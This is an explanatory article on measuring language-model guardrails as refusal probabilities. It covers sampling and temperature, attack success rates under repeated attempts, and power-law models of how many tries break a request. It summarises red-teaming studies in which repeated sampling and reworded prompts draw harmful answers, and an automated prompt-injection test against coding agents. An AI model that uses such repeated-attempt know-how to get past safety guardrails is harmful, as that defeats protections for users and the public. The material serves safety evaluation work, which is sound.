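# Refusal as a probability: how language model guardrails respond to attack effort, and how to measure it

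## What does it mean for a model to refuse with some probability?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, and many add filters that screen the user's message or the model's reply. The training and the filters together make up the system's guardrail.

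Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request once and then answer the identical request. Safety tests have mostly overlooked this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that evaluators focus on finding many different harmful inputs and sample only one or a few responses to each. A single refusal is weak evidence that a request is safe, since anyone who wants the answer can ask again. A fuller description of a guardrail gives the probability of refusal for each request.

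### How a model picks its words

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the scoring gives the same result every time under controlled conditions, and that the randomness comes from the decoder, which draws the next token according to these probabilities.

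Temperature sets how lopsided that lottery is. The softmax gives a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
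| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column, but raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of the least likely action from about 0.1% to about 8%.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value, the seed. With the same seed, model, text, software and hardware, the decoder makes the same draws and produces the same response, which is useful for debugging. Fixing the seed does not strengthen the guardrail, because the tester only repeats one set of draws, while users of the deployed system get others.

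A single sampled token can change whether the model refuses, because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. If one response opens with an apology and another with the first words of an answer, the first can end up refusing the request and the second complying with it.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is known as greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so in theory the same request should always get the same response.

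In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For a 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

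The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at different times, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When Thinking Machines used routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, such routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation.

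Rounding differences can also change whether a model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed only the batching for three small models at temperature zero and, after reviewing the apparent changes by hand, put the rate of genuine behavioural flips at about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 suspect cases, 22 flipped with the standard routines and none with batch-invariant ones. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that labels changed on 5 to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, though some of those changes came from the judge that assigned the labels. The rounding also has an effect at ordinary temperatures, where it shifts the token probabilities themselves, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

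For safety testing, though, temperature zero probably has a bigger problem than the flips. Greedy decoding returns one response even when the model's probabilities are spread over many, so it hides the variation that sampling would reveal, as Messing (2026) observes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Greedy decoding produced a harmful response to 1.6% of them, while 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1 produced at least one harmful response to 74.0%.

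### One attempt and its probability

An attempt is one prompt sent to the system and the one response sampled for it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempt into three stages. An attacker starts from a harmful request and writes a prompt, and the model responds. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then compares the response with the original request and labels it 1 for harmful or 0 for not.

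Chance can enter at every stage. The attacker may reword the request each time, the model samples its response, and a judge that is itself a language model may give different verdicts on the same text. In the worst case that *JudgeSense* (2026) records, a judge model gave inconsistent verdicts on more than a fifth of byte-identical prompts.

The compliance probability p is the chance that one pass through this chain ends in a 1. The refusal probability is 1 − p, provided that partial answers count as refusals. Other names for p, or for close relatives of it, are in circulation: Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write of a query's "elicitation probability", and Angell and colleagues of "query-risk". For a fixed prompt the definition comes to

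p = Σ P(response | prompt) × J(response),

where the sum runs over every response the model could give, P is the probability that the model gives it, and J is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. (For a judge that wavers, J is the probability of a harmful label.) Nobody can carry out this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of only 20 tokens. Testers have to estimate p by sampling responses and counting.

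The value of p depends on the whole setup, so changing the temperature, filter or judge gives a new p for the same request. It also depends on whether the attacker's wording is fixed. Jones and colleagues, like Angell and colleagues, hold the prompt fixed and let only the response vary. Feng and colleagues let the attacker write a new prompt at each attempt, so their success probability is in effect an average of p over all the wordings the attacker might produce.

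Statisticians call a single yes-or-no event with a fixed probability a Bernoulli trial. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, the number of harmful responses in n attempts follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k harmful responses is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among n attempts, and the average number is np. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt violates the independence assumption.

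A tester who tries a prompt with p = 0.01 once will see a refusal 99% of the time and record the prompt as safe. That refusal is almost no evidence that the prompt is safe, because a prompt with p = 0 would be refused only slightly more often, 100% of the time. Even ten attempts would all be refused about 90% of the time. With 100 attempts, the average number of harmful responses is one, but the tester has a 37% chance of seeing none, 37% of seeing exactly one and 26% of seeing two or more. Someone who needs only one harmful response is in a better position than the tester. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same value of p to show that 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though no single attempt has become more effective.

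### From one prompt to a test set

Evaluators rarely report p for single prompts. Instead, they report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack obtained a response that the judge labelled harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the figure is a share of attack goals. If an attacker fails 99 times on a request and then succeeds, the usual way of counting gives a success rate of 100% for that request.

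The number of tries therefore has to be part of the definition. ASR@N is the attack success rate when each request may be attempted up to N times and one success is enough. For a test set of M requests with compliance probabilities p₁ to p_M and independent attempts, the expected values are

ASR@1 = (1/M) Σ pᵢ

ASR@N = (1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ].

The term (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ is the chance that all N attempts on request i fail. ASR@1 is the average compliance probability. For larger N, ASR@N depends on how the individual probabilities are spread as well as on their average.

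A measured rate can vary for several reasons. Repeated samples of one prompt differ, as described above. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a prompt with no intent to get around the guardrail could shift p by several orders of magnitude. The rate also depends on the choice of requests, since some are much more likely than others to get an answer and another equally reasonable test set would contain a different mix. A test set usually includes only one wording of each request, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the differences between requests.

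Labels for the same response also vary between judges. Messing had three judge models label saved responses from a safety benchmark and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding requests to the test set does not reduce disagreement between judges.

The variance in outcomes can be divided exactly between the model's sampling and the choice of requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) does this with the law of total variance: the variance of a single outcome equals the variance of pᵢ across prompts plus the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance from resampling a given prompt. Suppose an even test set has 200 prompts, all with p = 0.01, and a lopsided one has 198 prompts with p = 0 and two with p = 1. The total variance is 0.0099 in both, but it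 comes entirely from resampling in the even set and entirely from differences between prompts in the lopsided one. A tester who makes one attempt per prompt may well see two harmful responses in either case, and cannot tell which kind of set it is.

### A rate per response and a rate per request

With one attempt per prompt, the share of responses that are harmful equals the share of requests that yield a harmful response, which may be why people confuse the two. With more attempts, they can differ. At 100 attempts per prompt, 1% of responses are still harmful on average in both test sets. The share of requests that yield at least one harmful response also stays at 1% in the lopsided set, where the same two prompts fail every time, but it rises to 63% in the even set.

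Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They gave two Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful prompts under 49 decoding settings, with 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The success rate per response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature lowered p for many prompts and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, so the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose.

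Operators and attackers need different rates. An operator who wants to know how many harmful responses the system produces needs the rate per response. With a million requests a day and p equal to one in a million for each, the system produces one harmful response a day on average. An attacker who wants one answer to one question needs the rate per request, which can't be calculated without specifying N.

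## How often does the same harmful request get a different answer?

ASR@N depends on how much the probability of compliance varies across requests. Two experiments on open models give some idea of this variation. Larsen collected 20 responses to each request, and Angell and colleagues collected 10,000.

### Twenty responses per request

Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larsen used the requests as written, without trying to get around the guardrail. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

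A prompt flips if its responses do not all get the same label. Over all 20 responses, 18 to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. The table also shows the share of prompts that flipped within the five responses at each temperature.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
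| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Mostly the same prompts flip at different temperatures. If flips at each temperature were independent, Llama's four flip rates would imply that at least 48% of prompts flip at one or more temperatures, but only 27% did.

Many of these flips involve a partial answer rather than a switch between a refusal and a harmful answer. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average flip rate over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Merging them with compliance gave 17.8%. The flip rate also depends on the judge. A second judge labelled the responses of two of the models, and counting only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop is not a clean estimate of judge error,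 because the responses judges disagree about are often the borderline ones that really do vary.

The instability is also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 of these requests. For 89% of them, the majority label covered less than 80% of the responses, compared with 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models complied with the copyright requests 46% of the time. It is debatable whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful in the sense that matters for most safety claims, and the models' training may well have left the question unsettled. Copyright requests make up 13% of this test set, so a set without them would probably have a noticeably lower flip rate.

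A prompt's wording only weakly predicted its instability. Prompts with openly alarming words were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18), and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21).

### Temperature changes consistency more than compliance

Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1, although the table seems to suggest that higher temperatures weaken the guardrail. One possible reason is that high-temperature text is less coherent, so fewer responses count as real help.

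Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found that temperature had little effect on the average failure rate. Broadwater repeatedly ran 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, and the failure rates of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The failure rate of a fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, fell from about 8% to about 3%. However, Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and at temperature 0 it made up 6.1 percentage points of that model's 7.8% failure rate, so most of the fall must have come from fewer garbled responses.

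Temperature does change how closely a response follows the model's usual refusal. Refusals tend to be formulaic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen2.5 model began with the same few words of apology. At temperature 2, far higher than in normal use, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a recognisable refusal, while the rest refused in other words.

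### What a flip rate measures

A flip rate depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. Suppose there are only two labels and the samples are independent. All n responses comply with probability pⁿ and all n refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing both labels is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, this approaches 100% as n grows:

| Compliance probability p | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
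| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 41.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 93.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 samples per prompt, a flip rate of 25% could mean that the model complies with a quarter of the prompts about half the time and never varies on the rest. It could also mean that every prompt has a compliance probability of about 1.4%. Flip rates are comparable only if the testers used the same number of samples per prompt, and even then they are a poor measure of how often the model complies.

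Broadwater also found that the share of prompts with no failures was lower for all four models under repeated sampling than with three samples per prompt. This is expected of any model whose failure probabilities are not all zero or one, since extra samples can reveal failures but can't undo them.

### What the stability index measures

Larsen gives each prompt a Safety Stability Index, the share of its responses that have the most common label. A prompt with 15 refusals, three partial answers and two compliant ones scores 15/20 = 0.75. With three labels, scores can range from about one third, when the responses are split almost evenly, to 1, when they all get the same label. The four models' average scores ranged from 0.938 to 0.965. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts scored below 0.8, which Larsen calls unstable.

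A high index does not mean that a model is safe, because a model that always complies also scores 1. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index of the four models but the lowest refusal rate, 78.5%.

The index is also nearly a restatement of the compliance rate. With only two labels and a compliance rate below one half, it equals one minus the compliance rate. Most of Larsen's prompts had low compliance rates, so the definition nearly guaranteed the negative rank correlations, between −0.47 and −0.70, that Larsen found between compliance rate and stability. Larsen took them as a sign that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests, but they aren't separate evidence about how models make decisions.

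A similar problem affects the most quotable result, which concerns how far one can trust a single test. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with what Larsen calls the ground truth 92.5% of the time when responses from all temperatures were pooled. At a fixed temperature the figures were:

| Temperature | Agreement of one response with the majority label |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
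| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 90.3% |

The ground truth here is the majority label of the same 20 samples that the single response comes from. The chance that a response drawn at random from the 20 has the majority label is the majority's share, which is the stability index. So the 92.5% is an average stability index and adds no new information.

The overlap also makes the model look more consistent than it is, especially in small samples. If a prompt has two possible labels and p = 0.5, a response picked at random from five will match the majority label of those five 69% of the time on average, while a fresh response would match it 50% of the time. With 20 responses, the 69% falls to 59%, though the model has not changed.

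I would put more weight on a different objection, which is that the majority label is the wrong target.

An attacker needs only one harmful answer. If a model complies with a request 6 times in 20, the majority label is "refusal", and a single test that ends in a refusal counts as correct. Taking more samples only makes that label more certain. Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature. That may be enough to determine the majority label, but if a model complies 1% of the time, ten samples will usually all be refusals.

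Larsen looks at repeated asking separately. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one compliant response in 20, and for half of these an attacker would need about two tries or fewer on average. That figure excludes the other 87% of combinations, where an attacker might need hundreds of tries or might never succeed. Telling these cases apart would require many more samples.

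### Ten thousand responses per request

Angell and colleagues compared one greedy response with 10,000 samples on four other models besides Llama-3.1-8B. They took the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and repeated each one word for word, without any attack. A small judge model scored every response between 0 and 1, and they counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
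| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe by the usual test. In the greedy column, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to five requests, Phi-4 to three and Olmo-3-7B to one. After 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful response to about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B.

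The ranking of models can also reverse as the number of samples grows. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful responses to more. This can happen when one model is fairly likely to comply with a few requests and the other has a very small chance of complying with each of many. The ranking from few samples matters more for someone who asks once, and the ranking from many samples for someone who can ask thousands of times.

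The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of samples, so the jump is not due only to repeated sampling. The judge also scored 10,000 responses per request, so a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly count as successes 63% of the requests that the model never answered. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 50 unchanged requests, the attack success rate was 50%, 80% or 100% depending on which of three judges they used. The figures for 10,000 samples are therefore less certain than their decimals suggest, although judge error alone would not easily explain the large differences between models tested with the same judge.

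### Most requests near zero, and a minority in between

On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, these small models' compliance probabilities cluster near zero, with fewer at intermediate values. Larsen, using a different judge from the one in the table of flip rates, found that 68% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B got the same label all 20 times. The model refused 83% of the time overall, so most of these consistent prompts were always refused. For another 18% of prompts, the label varied but at least 80% of responses got the same one. The remaining 14% were more mixed.

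Probabilities near zero can still differ widely. Angell and colleagues estimated very small probabilities by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and correcting for the difference. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated p at roughly 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B, 1 in a million for Phi-4 and 1 in 5,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. Sampling each model 20 times would almost certainly give an estimate of zero for all three, but an attacker would need about 1,500 times as many attempts on average with Llama as with Qwen.

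Some requests may have a compliance probability of exactly zero. A filter that always blocks a request, or a decoder that discards unlikely tokens, can rule out every harmful response. Without these, a model that samples from its full vocabulary could in principle produce any text, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Feng and colleagues allow for requests that never succeed in an extension of their model, where a fraction π of requests have p = 0 and the values of p for the rest follow a smooth distribution. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. No finite run of refusals can show that a given request has p = 0. If a model refuses 10,000 times in a row, p is probably below about 3 in 10,000, but it could be anywhere below that.

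The probability that a model complies with a request also depends on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For the request about xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. That figure is the largest of 25 estimates, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates yielded harmful answers sooner. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the average rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled harmful requests rose from 13.1% with the original wording to 91.5% with the most effective of several styles.

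### The leading commercial models

No experiment of comparable depth on the leading commercial models of 2026 appears to be public. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers at average rates of 2.5 to 4.3% on one benchmark and 3.4 to 5.5% on another, but these averages do not show how the risk is spread across requests.

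The closest measurement of this variation comes from Jordan's (2026) study of persuasion, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which required prompts that models refused only some of the time. In August 2026, Jordan put 7,664 benchmark prompts to six models at their default settings. Jordan then sent each refused prompt four more times, except the clearly harmful ones. Counting only replies on which two judges agreed, the share of these repeated prompts that drew both a refusal and a non-refusal was 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

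These figures show that newer and larger models still give mixed answers, but they can't be used to rank the models. The share for GPT-5.6 sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% under other reasonable ways of handling disagreements between the judges. That model may also sample less randomly by default, since 23% of pairs of its replies in the main experiment were exactly identical. The results cover only refusals that the model itself wrote. About half of Opus 5's refusals in the first round came from a separate filter, and Jordan left those out of the repeat test.

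Jordan's data also show that selecting borderline prompts from only a few samples can overstate how often models comply with them. The models complied with the selected prompts 42.3% of the time during selection, but only 23.1% of the time when Jordan tested them again. Some prompts had probably qualified because the models happened to comply once or twice.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of clearly harmful requests. It gave 19 models 15 biology requests that any model should refuse, repeated each request five times at temperature 0.7, and counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models, refused all 75 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times, GLM-5 refused 55 times, and three models, including Mistral Large 3, refused only once each. The totals do not show whether Gemini's three non-refusals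 all came from the same request. Five attempts per request are also too few to detect low probabilities of compliance.

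## Why does success grow with the number of attempts, and what sets its speed?

A compliance probability too low to show up in five attempts can still matter to an attacker who makes thousands. Each attempt at a request fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer within N attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

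The chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to N at first. Later attempts add less because the attacker is increasingly likely to have succeeded already. With p = 1%, the chance passes 50% at 69 attempts, 95% at 299 and 99% at 459.

For small p, the chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)ᴺ, is very close to e^(−pN), so it depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. If p is a tenth as large, reaching the same chance of success takes about ten times as many attempts. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with N. At p = 1%, each additional 100 attempts reduce it to about 37% of its previous value.

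In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted such curves for 159 harmful requests to several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, and found the exponential decline for each request. I think this is weak evidence that the attempts are independent. The usual estimator of success within N attempts uses only a request's total number of successes and ignores their order, so it gives a nearly exponential curve whether or not the attempts are independent.

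### Why the average is not enough

It is tempting to put ASR@1 into the formula for a single request, instead of working out the chance for each request and averaging the results. That can go badly wrong. The first and last rows below correspond to the even and lopsided test sets described earlier, and all three sets have an ASR@1 of 1%:

| Compliance probabilities in the set | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
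| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% for one request in ten, 0 for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At the same average p, ASR@N is lower when p varies across requests, because increases in p bring diminishing returns. Suppose two requests each have p = 1%. Each then has a 63% chance of yielding a harmful answer within 100 attempts. If one request's p rises to 2% and the other's falls to zero, their average p is unchanged, but the first request's chance of success rises only to 87% while the second's falls to zero, so the average chance drops to 43%.

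The top and bottom rows of the table show the extremes. For a given ASR@1, ASR@N is at most 1 − (1 − ASR@1)ᴺ, which it reaches when all requests have the same p, and at least ASR@1. A given ASR@N likewise limits the possible values of ASR@1. Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand and found that about 42% of their 50 plain requests yielded a harmful answer at least once in 100 attempts, so the average compliance probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 42%.

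A recent test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, illustrates how large the error can be in practice. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives results for an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without an extra layer of protection against prompt injection, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but nine scenarios withstood all 200. If the success probability had been 9.26% in every scenario, the chance of even one withstanding all 200 attempts would have been about one in seven million.

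The success rate per attempt was also a poor guide to how models compared. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, less than a third of the rate for Fable 5.1. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 31 for Fable 5.1. These figures describe whole systems rather than single models, because filters redirected requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the answered requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. Following hidden instructions is also a different failure from answering a harmful request, though the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

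The average success rate predicts better when attempts are few and probabilities are low. On a separate benchmark of prompt injections collected in public competitions, Anthropic reports success rates against Opus 5 of 0.4% after one attempt, 3.6% after ten and 4.8% after 15. Putting 0.4% into the formula for a single request gives 3.9% for ten attempts, which is slightly too high, and 5.8% for 15, which is further off.

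Feng and colleagues consider an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt and is content with an answer to any of them. Each attempt then succeeds with the average probability, ASR@1, however much that probability varies between requests. For each of the three test sets in the table, this attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Heterogeneity lowers the chance of success only for an attacker who has to keep trying the same request.

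### Averaging over a spread of probabilities

To work out ASR@N for a more realistic test set, one needs a description of how p varies between requests. Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The density at p is

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where the constant B(α, β) makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. The mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls the shape near p = 0, and β controls it near p = 1. When α is below 1, the curve shoots up towards zero, so the set contains many requests that the model almost never answers. When both parameters equal 1, the curve is flat. The Beta distribution is convenient mainly because the integrals below have exact solutions, and nothing about language models requires it.

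Call a request unbroken if every attempt at it so far has failed. A request with compliance probability p is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The expected share of unbroken requests is the average of this quantity over the Beta distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)ᴺ p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β),

with p running from 0 to 1. The two powers of 1 − p combine into (1 − p)^(β+N−1). What remains under the integral is the numerator of another Beta density, with β + N in place of β, so the integral equals B(α, β + N) and

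1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

The next step uses the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. Since B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), the two factors of Γ(α) cancel, leaving

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

Up to here the result is exact. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). This is easiest to see for α = 1, where it equals 1/(β + N), which is close to 1/N once N is much larger than β. Stirling's approximation for factorials gives the general case. The law is therefore

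1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

This relationship is called a power law. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α), whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts for each request, but only as a power law when averaged over the whole set, because the easy requests break first and leave the hard ones. After N failed attempts, the compliance probabilities of the unbroken requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + N. Their mean has dropped to α/(α + β + N), even though each request's own probability has stayed the same.

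Fertility researchers use the same model, as described in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*. Each couple has a fixed chance of conceiving per cycle, and these chances follow a Beta distribution across couples. Couples with high chances tend to conceive early and leave the group, so the average chance among those still trying falls with each cycle, even though no couple's own chance changes.

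### A worked case

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. The average compliance probability is then 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but half of the requests have a p below about 4%. The exact formula gives these results:

| Attempts N | ASR@N | ASR@N if every request had the average p | Average p of requests still unbroken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% | 2.8% |
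| 100 | 73.6% | over 99.9% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.9% | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.9% | 0.0040% |

The ratio Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, so the unbroken share is roughly 1.69 × N^(−0.4). Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces that share to 10^(−0.4), or about 40%, of its previous value. In a test set of 159 requests, the number used in the simulations, about 42 would remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 17 after 1,000 and 7 after 10,000.

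Because of this slow decline, the last few requests take far more attempts than the rest. The attacker gets an answer to half of the requests within about 17 attempts each and to 90% within about 1,170, but reaching 99% takes about 371,000. If every request had the average p, 49 attempts each would be enough to reach 99%.

The power law is inaccurate for small N. For N = 10 it gives an unbroken share of 67%, when the exact figure is 59%, and for N = 1 it gives an impossible 169%. Feng and colleagues correct most of this error by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which here adds 3.7 to the number of attempts. The formula then gives 59% for N = 10.

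### The hardest requests set the exponent

After N attempts, the unbroken requests are roughly those with p below 1/N, because a request with p well above 1/N has almost certainly broken and one with p well below it almost certainly hasn't. In the worked case, 30% of requests have p below 1 in 100, and 26% are still unbroken after 100 attempts. Similarly, 12% have p below 1 in 1,000, and 11% are still unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

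The exponent is α because the Beta density is nearly proportional to p^(α−1) near p = 0, where the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) is close to 1. The share of requests with p below a small value x is therefore roughly proportional to x^α, and setting x = 1/N gives N^(−α). The easy requests, and the parameter β that describes them, affect only the constant that multiplies N^(−α).

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general version that does not need the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the unbroken share falls as N^(−b) for large N if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). For example, if the compliance probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, b is 1, whether that maximum is 1% or 100%. Ten times as many attempts then leave about a tenth as many requests unbroken.

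Schaeffer and colleagues recount that in 2024 two research groups, one studying models solving maths problems and the other studying attacks on guardrails, found that −log of the average success rate under repeated sampling fell roughly as a power law, aN^(−b). When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to 1 − ASR@N, so the derivation reproduces this formula, with a = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) and b = α. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a Beta distribution to derive the same kind of law for solving tasks.

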